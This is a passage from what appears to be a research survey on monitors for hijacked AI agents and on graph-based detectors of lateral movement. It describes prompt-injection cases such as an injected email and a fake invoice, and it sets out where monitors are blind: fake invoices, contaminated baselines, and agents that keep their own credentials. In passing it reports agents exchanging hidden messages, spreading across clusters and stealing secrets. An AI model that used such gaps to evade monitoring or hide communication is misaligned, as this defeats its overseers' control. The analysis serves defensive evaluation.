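The paper's abstract gives the full-coverage results for the original tasks. Sequeira and colleagues consider this a fair comparison because the policies for Progent and CaMeL also draw on the full benchmark. This is partly reasonable, since they updated Progent's lists using harmless runs from the larger set. But the monitor won't have already learned from a company's next run, so the held-out results are a better guide to how Agent-Sentry would perform in use.

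On the original tasks, the held-out rule-based version blocked more attacks than Progent but also stopped about twice as many harmless runs. The rule-based version beat Progent on both measures only with full coverage. CaMeL blocked nearly every attack but completed none of the tasks for the three AgentDyn agents.

Progent did badly on the larger set mainly because of two agents. It allowed only 9.0% of the travel agent's harmless runs and 38.9% of the office assistant's, compared with at least 81% for the other five. Progent appears to block more attacks than Agent-Sentry because their rates were calculated differently. Progent's 97.7% is the share blocked across all attacks, whereas Agent-Sentry's 96.8% is the average of seven agents' rates. Averaged the same way, Progent's rate is 95.9%.

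A held-out attack could have the same goal as an attack in Agent-Sentry's training data, because Sequeira and colleagues paired the benchmarks' 63 attack goals with many different user tasks.

Attacks are also far more common in these tests than a company would normally expect. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations, including those of TraceAegis and Agent-Sentry. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. If 2% of runs were attacks, precision would be about 35% with Agent-Sentry's best held-out rates and about 37% with TraceAegis's best clinic results, so roughly two in three alerts would be false.

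### The same recipient for two purposes

An action alone may not reveal an attack. In some of the office assistant's tasks, the user asks the agent to email Lily White. In another, the user asks it only to delete a calendar event, but an injected instruction tells it to send Lily a message written by the attacker. The tool and recipient are the same in both cases, so Progent allows the attacker's email along with the legitimate ones if its list includes Lily's address, and blocks them all if it doesn't.

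In the attack, Lily's address came from a tool's output rather than the user's request. Agent-Sentry treats this as suspicious but not as proof of an attack, because a user might legitimately ask the agent to email everyone invited to a meeting. The first two checks therefore leave the decision to the judge, which finds that the user did not ask the agent to email anyone and blocks the message.

Knowing the source of the data isn't always enough to tell whether an action is legitimate. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay the bill described in a file. The account number is new and comes from an untrusted source, but the user asked for this payment. The judge therefore looks for instructions to the agent, since an ordinary bill only describes what is owed. A realistic fake invoice with the attacker's account number contains no such instructions, and Sequeira and colleagues say the judge won't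 reliably stop the payment.

Whether an interaction is suspicious depends on the agent's job as well as the user's request. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes a detector that judges each interaction against the purpose for which a company deployed the agent. For an agent that analyses security incidents, text that looks like an attack may be normal input. Someone may also try to use an agent for something outside its job through a request that shows no sign of an attack.

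Agent-Sentry's judge alone did almost as well as the whole system, allowing 98.0% of harmless runs in the larger set and blocking 95.4% of attacks. The learned baseline therefore mainly saves time. With the XGBoost classifier, only 3.1% of actions reach the judge, which cuts the average delay per run from 2.4 seconds to 0.07 seconds. The baseline should also make the system less sensitive to the wording of the judge's prompt. With a less carefully written prompt, the judge alone allowed only 82.0% of harmless runs and blocked 75.5% of attacks.

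Abbasi and colleagues' results also suggest that judging an action's purpose may work better in new settings than relying on learned patterns. They trained five detectors on one benchmark and tested them on AgentDojo, and none ranked attacks above harmless runs more often than chance. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta that asks a language model whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. It needed no training on either benchmark and scored 0.930, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Meta had previously evaluated it on AgentDojo, so this score may be too high.

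### New tasks, tools and models

A baseline can become outdated without any attack, because an agent's honest behaviour changes too. The two papers tested little of this.

| Change | TraceAegis | Agent-Sentry |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual but honest tasks | Not tested | Tested with a new style of request |
| A new tool | Not tested | Not tested |
| A new model behind the agent | Not tested | Changed along with the tasks, not separately |
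| Misuse in the learning period | Not tested | Not tested |

To test Agent-Sentry on new tasks, Sequeira and colleagues fitted it on the larger set and ran it on the original benchmark tasks. The XGBoost version still blocked 90.9% of attacks, but it allowed only 64.4% of harmless runs. The rule-based version blocked 95.0% of attacks and allowed 79.1% of harmless runs.

They give two reasons for the extra false alarms. Users in the original tasks leave details such as account numbers for the agent to find in files or emails, so legitimate actions look more like injected ones. The original tasks also use sequences of tools that the larger set lacks. But the model behind the agent also changed, from mainly Qwen 3.5 to mainly GPT-4o-mini, and the test can't separate the effect of this change from the other two.

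TraceAegis would flag any legitimate run that used a new tool, because the run would contain an unfamiliar unit, until someone updated the baseline. Abbasi and colleagues measured a similar problem in simpler detectors of their own by hiding the names of familiar tools. For a small neural network that took the sequence of tools as input, the false positive rate rose from 4.5% with every name visible to 73.7% with every name hidden. Hiding some names at random during training kept the rate at or below 7%.

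The closest evidence on the effect of changing the model comes from tests on agents that fail at their tasks rather than agents under attack. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) replaced the model that played the user, not the agent's own model. The score of a detector that compared a run's text with the text of successful runs fell from 0.805 to 0.547, close to chance. A detector that read the internal state of the agent's model scored 0.781 before the change and 0.810 after.

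A detection system can cope with change by treating it as weak evidence. *MCPShield* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to compare a tool server's recent behaviour with an earlier period. The model is told that new tools and new web domains can be harmless, and that it should give a high score only if the server's behaviour contradicts its tools' descriptions or has risky side effects.

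### When the learning period contains misuse

Sequeira and colleagues suggest updating Agent-Sentry regularly with newly observed runs. This would help the monitor keep up with changes in normal behaviour, but if an update included an undetected attack, the monitor could come to treat that attack as normal. The researchers knew which of their runs were harmless because they had generated them, whereas a company often has to assume that its past runs were harmless. At OpenAI, agents were already exchanging messages through the internal package server in late May 2026, so a monitor trained on their activity in June could have treated those messages as normal.

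Such a mistake would be hard to undo in TraceAegis. New runs can add to its record of how tools relate to each other but can't remove anything, so a single bad run could make its sequence count as normal permanently. The rules about data are somewhat better protected, because TraceAegis prompts the language model to keep conditions that appear in most runs and drop outliers. This doesn't help if the bad run is the only example of its sequence.

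In Agent-Sentry, an attack mislabelled as harmless could put the attacker's address on the list of known values. It could also weaken the rule-based classifier, which blocks a pattern outright only if the pattern never occurs in a training run labelled harmless. A single mislabelled attack could make the classifier treat that attack's pattern as ambiguous and leave the decision to the later checks.

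Some evidence on the effect of contamination comes from image classifiers rather than AI agents. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports a test on a classifier with a backdoor, a hidden pattern in an image that makes the classifier give the wrong answer. When the detector's trusted examples contained the same backdoor, detection declined gradually, and the detector's ranking score was still above 0.87 with 5% of the examples contaminated. Examples with a different backdoor made almost no difference. If agent monitors behave the same way, a contaminated baseline would mainly hide repeats of the misuse it contained.

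## Lateral-movement detectors for company networks: accuracy and false alarms

Security teams were learning baselines long before companies used AI agents. To find lateral movement, they often build one baseline for the whole network, covering which machines and accounts normally log in to which others. This can reveal a hop between two machines, whereas a kernel monitor follows activity on only one. Studies from 2026 show that many of the high accuracy figures published for these detectors came from unrealistically easy tests.

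### Drawing logins as arrows

Lateral-movement detectors usually represent a network as a graph, with each machine or account as a point and each login or connection as an arrow between two points. Larroche (2026), in *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors*, describes lateral movements as anomalous arrows in this graph. Larroche also notes that rules for detecting particular attack tools can cause many false alarms, because attackers often use the same remote-management software as administrators. A graph detector instead learns which arrows are usual during a training period, then gives less likely new arrows higher scores.

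Suppose an agent's service account logs in to a code server 600 times and a test-data server 400 times during a month of training. The next day it logs in to a third server. The simplest detector raises an alert because it has never recorded a login from that account to that server.

People and programs constantly make first-time connections. In *Hopper*, Ho, Dhiman and colleagues (2021) studied 15 months of logins at the file-storage company Dropbox. Even after they removed most of the routine logins, flagging every connection missing from recent history would have produced over 24,000 alerts.

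More advanced detectors therefore use the rest of the graph to estimate how likely a new arrow is. Suppose ten other machines also use the code server and the test-data server. If eight of them regularly log in to the third server, a detector might estimate a likelihood of 0.8 and give the agent's login an anomaly score of 0.2. If the third server holds payroll records and none of the ten has ever contacted it, the likelihood might be 0.001 and the score 0.999.

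A graph of logins doesn't show what an account did after logging in. If an attacker makes the agent copy everything on the code server, the graph shows only another login on a route it already contains.

### CyberGFM

*CyberGFM* (King, Trindade and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from language models to estimate these likelihoods. The system takes random walks through the graph, starting at one machine and repeatedly following an arrow chosen at random. It treats a walk such as "laptop → code server → build machine → test server" as a sentence and the machines as its words.

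CyberGFM trains a small version of BERT, a well-known language model, to predict hidden words from the rest of the sentence. A second round of training focuses on the end of the walk. To score a new login, CyberGFM takes a walk that ends at the source machine and estimates how likely the destination is to come next. It learns only from harmless traffic, so a company wouldn't need labelled examples of attacks.

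King and colleagues tested it on three public datasets:

- LANL contains logs from a real network of about 16,000 machines, released by Los Alamos National Laboratory in 2015. They include a practice attack by a red team, a group of security specialists who play the attackers.
- OpTC, released by the US defence research agency DARPA in 2020, comes from a simulated company network of about 1,000 workstations and includes three red-team attacks.
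- UNSW-NB15 covers a test network of 50 machines and nine kinds of attack.

The papers report two measures of ranking. AUC measures how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless events, and random guessing scores 0.5. Average precision is the mean precision over all levels of recall. It is harder to score well on when attacks are rare, because random guessing then scores only the share of events that are attacks.

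| Detector | Average precision: OpTC | Average precision: UNSW-NB15 | Average precision: LANL |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2V | 35.2% | 68.1% | 6.1% |
| Pikachu | 38.8% | 91.9% | 14.3% |
| Euler | 64.2% | 79.2% | 6.3% |
| Argus | 78.5% | 91.8% | 22.8% |
| CyberGFM, ignoring the order of events | 89.8% | 98.7% | 76.0% |
| CyberGFM, walks forward in time only | 88.7% | 99.3% | 57.0% |

(This Argus is a graph detector from 2024, not the kernel monitor of the same name.)

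A larger version of CyberGFM scored 90% on LANL, where guessing would have scored about 0.15% because the test set had 439 attacks among roughly 300,000 harmless arrows. The UNSW-NB15 result is much less informative because attacks made up well over half of the test set. N2V scored 68.1% there even though its AUC was 0.39, which is worse than guessing.

CyberGFM also had an advantage that a company wouldn't have, because it could learn from harmless traffic recorded during and after the attack. King and colleagues explain that they didn't separate training and test data by date because many LANL machines don't appear in the logs until the attack or later, and CyberGFM can't score a machine that was missing from its training data.

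### How the July 2026 study changed the tests

Larroche examined how researchers had prepared LANL and OpTC for earlier tests. Six detectors had been tested on LANL, each on a different part of it.

Some papers made detection easier by filtering the data. Pikachu left out a random selection of uncompromised users, and MLTracer, another detector, kept only the compromised ones. Both choices reduce false alarms, but a real defender doesn't know in advance which accounts an attacker has taken over. Euler and Argus kept only logins that used NTLM, an older Windows protocol. The red team's labelled logins all happened to use it, so this filter removed harmless logins and no attacks.

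Euler and Argus also divide time into windows and merge repeated logins within a window into one arrow. A longer window therefore changes the number of test cases and the share that are attacks, so the score can change even if the detector is no better or worse.

OpTC has a different problem, because DARPA didn't label individual events. Researchers commonly counted all traffic from a compromised machine as lateral movement, so detectors got credit for flagging the machine's ordinary traffic. This method produced about 25,000 connections labeled malicious. Larroche checked the logs against the red team's report and found 1,359 malicious connections, of which only 249 involved lateral movement.

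Larroche then reran Pikachu, Euler and Argus ten times each, with the best settings from their original papers. For LANL, Larroche trained the detectors on the first 41 hours, before the attack began, and tested them on all later remote logins. The prepared dataset had 702 malicious events among 369.6 million. For OpTC, the detectors were trained on six days without attacks and tested on the three days with them.

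| Detector | LANL: original | LANL: rerun | OpTC: original | OpTC: rerun, all malicious activity | OpTC: rerun, lateral movement only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pikachu | – | 0.00% | – | 0.52% | 0.01% |
| Euler | 5.23% | 0.02% | 8.8% | 0.51% | 0.00% |
| Argus | 32.27% | 0.09% | 80.74% | 3.36% | 0.01% |

The figures are average precision, which Pikachu's developers hadn't reported. A value of 0.09% corresponds to about 1,100 false alarms for each real attack.

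On LANL, AUC fell only slightly for Argus (from 0.998 to 0.984) and Euler (from 0.991 to 0.980), so both still look nearly perfect by AUC alone. Pikachu's AUC fell much further, from 0.94 to 0.78, but the order of the three stayed the same.

The order did change on OpTC, where Argus fell from first to last in AUC for lateral movement alone. All three detectors had an AUC close to 0.5, about what random guessing would give. Argus still had the highest average precision for malicious activity of all kinds.

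Forty-one hours is less training data than a company would normally have, and it can't cover a full working week, so longer training might reduce the false alarms. But Euler's and Argus's developers had trained them on the same 41 hours of LANL, so the short training doesn't explain why the scores fell.

CyberGFM wasn't part of the rerun, but its developers used several of the practices that Larroche criticises, including the NTLM filter and the broad labels for OpTC. They ran all the detectors on the same data, so there is fair evidence that CyberGFM was the best of them in that setting. Its 76% on LANL is weak evidence of how it would perform on a full stream of company logins.

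### One detector, very different scores

*A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Zhao and Hassan, 2026) reached a conclusion similar to Larroche's, although the two studies' results at first seem to contradict each other. It tested five detectors on the same events, time windows and labels. Euler's average precision on LANL rose from 3.5% to 42.3%, whereas it had fallen sharply in Larroche's July study.

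Much of the gap probably comes from how common the attacks were. In Zhao and Hassan's LANL test data, 0.6% of the arrows were malicious, about 3,000 times the share in Larroche's version. Average precision falls as attacks get rarer, even if the detector separates them from harmless events just as well.

Zhao and Hassan also built a deliberately simple detector with no neural network. It performed best on two of their four datasets, although one of these was OpTC, where attacks made up 97.6% of the test data. A different detector performed best on each of the other two, so they found no consistent benefit from using more complex detectors.

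Changing only the length of the time window shifted average precision by an average of 38% relative to the best window. Pikachu's original method also used the labelled test data to set its alert threshold. When Zhao and Hassan set the threshold beforehand, the share of LANL attack campaigns that Pikachu detected fell from 59.6% to zero. *Are We There Yet?* (2025), an earlier replication of the same five detectors, also found that the window length and other settings strongly affected the results.

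### Why a 0.1% error rate is too high

Suppose a company has a million logins a day and ten of them are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious logins and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

- It catches 9 of the 10 malicious logins.
- It flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless logins.
- Precision is 9/1,009, or about 0.9%.

More generally, if *b* is the share of logins that are malicious, *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate, then precision is *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). When *b* is tiny, most alerts are false unless *f* is tiny too. For half of this company's alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 111,000 harmless logins.

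The example uses assumptions that favor the detector. Malicious events were about one-fifth as common in Larroche's version of LANL, where the same detector would have a precision of about 0.17%. Recall of 90% at this false positive rate is also optimistic. Zhao and Hassan's simple detector caught 34% of the attacks on LANL at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and under 4% on each of the other three datasets.

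A company doesn't need to catch every malicious login. Almost all the logins labelled malicious in LANL came from one compromised machine, so an analyst who investigated any of them could have found the rest. If a stricter threshold caught only three of the ten malicious logins but wrongly flagged 0.001% of the harmless ones, the company would get about ten false alarms and three real ones. Analysts could reasonably check that many in a day, and any one of the real alarms would be enough to start an investigation.

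### Ranking, grouping and correlating alerts

A team can also fix the number of alerts in advance. It ranks the day's activity by how suspicious it looks and investigates only the top of the list, so it misses any attack ranked lower.

*Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2026) tested this on LANL with a limit of ten alerts a day. The detector, developed at the bank Wells Fargo, compares each user's day with that user's history and with similar users. About 5% of its alerts were real, and it caught 7 of the 60 days on which the red team used someone's account. A simpler detector that only counted things such as logins and failures caught 11 of the 60 with the same limit. The test included every compromised account but only a tenth of the others, so precision on the full network would probably have been lower.

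Ghantasala and colleagues also planted artificial attacks in the data. The AUC was about 0.97 for noisy attacks, such as repeated password guessing, but only 0.70 for attacks consisting of a few successful logins from unfamiliar machines, which most resemble the use of a stolen credential. A budget limits the work but doesn't fix a ranking that puts quiet attacks in the middle of the list.

Grouping related logins gives the detector better evidence. In one of Ho and colleagues' examples, an attacker who controls Alice's laptop logs in to a server as Alice, finds Bob's credentials there and uses them to enter a second server. Each login may look ordinary by itself, but together they form a path that starts with Alice, switches to Bob's account and reaches a machine Alice has never used. Ho and colleagues' detector, Hopper, looks for paths with both a switch of credentials and a new destination.

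Sometimes Bob has also used the first server recently, and the logs don't show which of the two users made the next login. Hopper ranks these unclear paths by how rare their steps are and alerts only on the most suspicious, with a budget of five alerts a day in the main test. It also merges repeated alerts about the same route on the same day.

Hopper detected 309 of 327 attacks, or 94.5%, with about nine false alarms a day. Dropbox's red team carried out one of the attacks and the researchers simulated the others. An earlier detector produced nearly eight times as many false alarms when it caught the same number of attacks. Of the 18 attacks Hopper missed, nine involved errors in the records of who owned a machine or what kind it was. The other nine followed routes that legitimate users had already used.

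Much of the improvement came from filtering logins before detection began. Dropbox recorded about 1.8 million logins a day during the test, and the researchers' filters removed more than 99% of them. A company with messier records or looser permissions might not be able to filter out as many safely. Even nine false alarms a day add up to more than 3,000 a year, possibly in a year with no real attacks.

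Correlation means requiring separate kinds of evidence to agree. If the company with a million logins added a second signal with the same 90% recall and 0.1% false positive rate, and the two signals made mistakes independently, both would flag about eight of the ten malicious logins and only one harmless one. In practice, their mistakes often coincide. For example, a software release can give an agent a new server to contact and a new credential on the same morning, so both signals might raise a false alarm. The correlated alert also needs the right priority, as Hugging Face found when its triage system connected the signals but didn't alert the person on call.

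### What carries over to AI agents

Like other baselines, a login graph works best for an agent with a narrow, stable job. Such an agent's first login to a payroll server should stand out whether an attacker stole its credential or manipulated the agent.

Some methods that reduce false alarms could also let a compromised agent go undetected. Hopper looks for a switch of credentials, but a manipulated agent may keep using its own. If the agent logged in from its server to the payroll server under its usual account, Hopper would treat the path as benign.

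Filtering out automated logins is also risky. With the security team's approval, Ho and colleagues removed over 16 million logins at Dropbox that non-human accounts had made along about 30 routes. That was reasonable for narrow jobs such as copying files between servers. An AI agent's regular logins could look just as routine in the logs, but the agent may be able to do far more once logged in.

Ho and colleagues also assumed that a person would carry out each login by hand, and they excluded malware that spreads by itself. The agents that broke into Hugging Face moved without a person directing each step, and hundreds of them worked at once. Such an attack might create more unusual logins to detect, but nobody has tested Hopper on one.

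Many agents run in containers that exist for only one task. If each container appears in the logs as a new machine, CyberGFM would have no history for it and couldn't score its connections. A company could use the agent's account as the graph node instead, if no other agent shares it.

These detectors also cover only part of what an agent can access. Larroche defines lateral movement as moving between machines on the same local network. An agent that takes on a more powerful cloud role may not contact any new machine, so a company would have to add roles to the graph to record the change. The Drift thefts took place in Salesforce accounts, outside the victims' own networks.

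Most of the detectors that Zhao and Hassan tested are also slow, because they collect events into a window before scoring any of them. Zhao and Hassan replayed 18 combinations of detector and dataset, and none could raise an alert as events arrived. The median wait was 40 minutes. That might have been soon enough at Hugging Face, where the agents took up to 13 hours to spread across the clusters, but not against the agent that began taking secrets from a Key Vault within five minutes of starting its search.

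No public dataset appears to record AI agents moving between machines in a company network. LANL and OpTC date from before companies used such agents. The closest dataset is *ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, October 2026), which its developers believe is the first devoted to network traffic from agents running on the user's side. It covers 3,114 agent runs, including 416 that involved cybersecurity misuse. Each run had its own isolated network, so the data doesn't show agents moving through a shared one.

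Li and colleagues tested 13 methods of identifying malicious runs from encrypted traffic. Every method classified more than 90% of the 209 test runs correctly, but only 20 were malicious, so labeling every run harmless would also have been right 90% of the time. Seven methods caught fewer than half of the malicious runs. One of the better ones caught 17 of the 20 and wrongly flagged 2 of the 189 harmless runs.

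Attacks on a website were the easiest to recognise because they involved distinctive network activity such as scanning. Four of the methods caught nearly all of these attacks but none of the runs in which an agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape a sandbox, since that traffic looked like ordinary coding. In every malicious run, the agent was given the harmful task at the start, so ANT doesn't test whether traffic can reveal that an attacker has taken over an agent partway through legitimate work.
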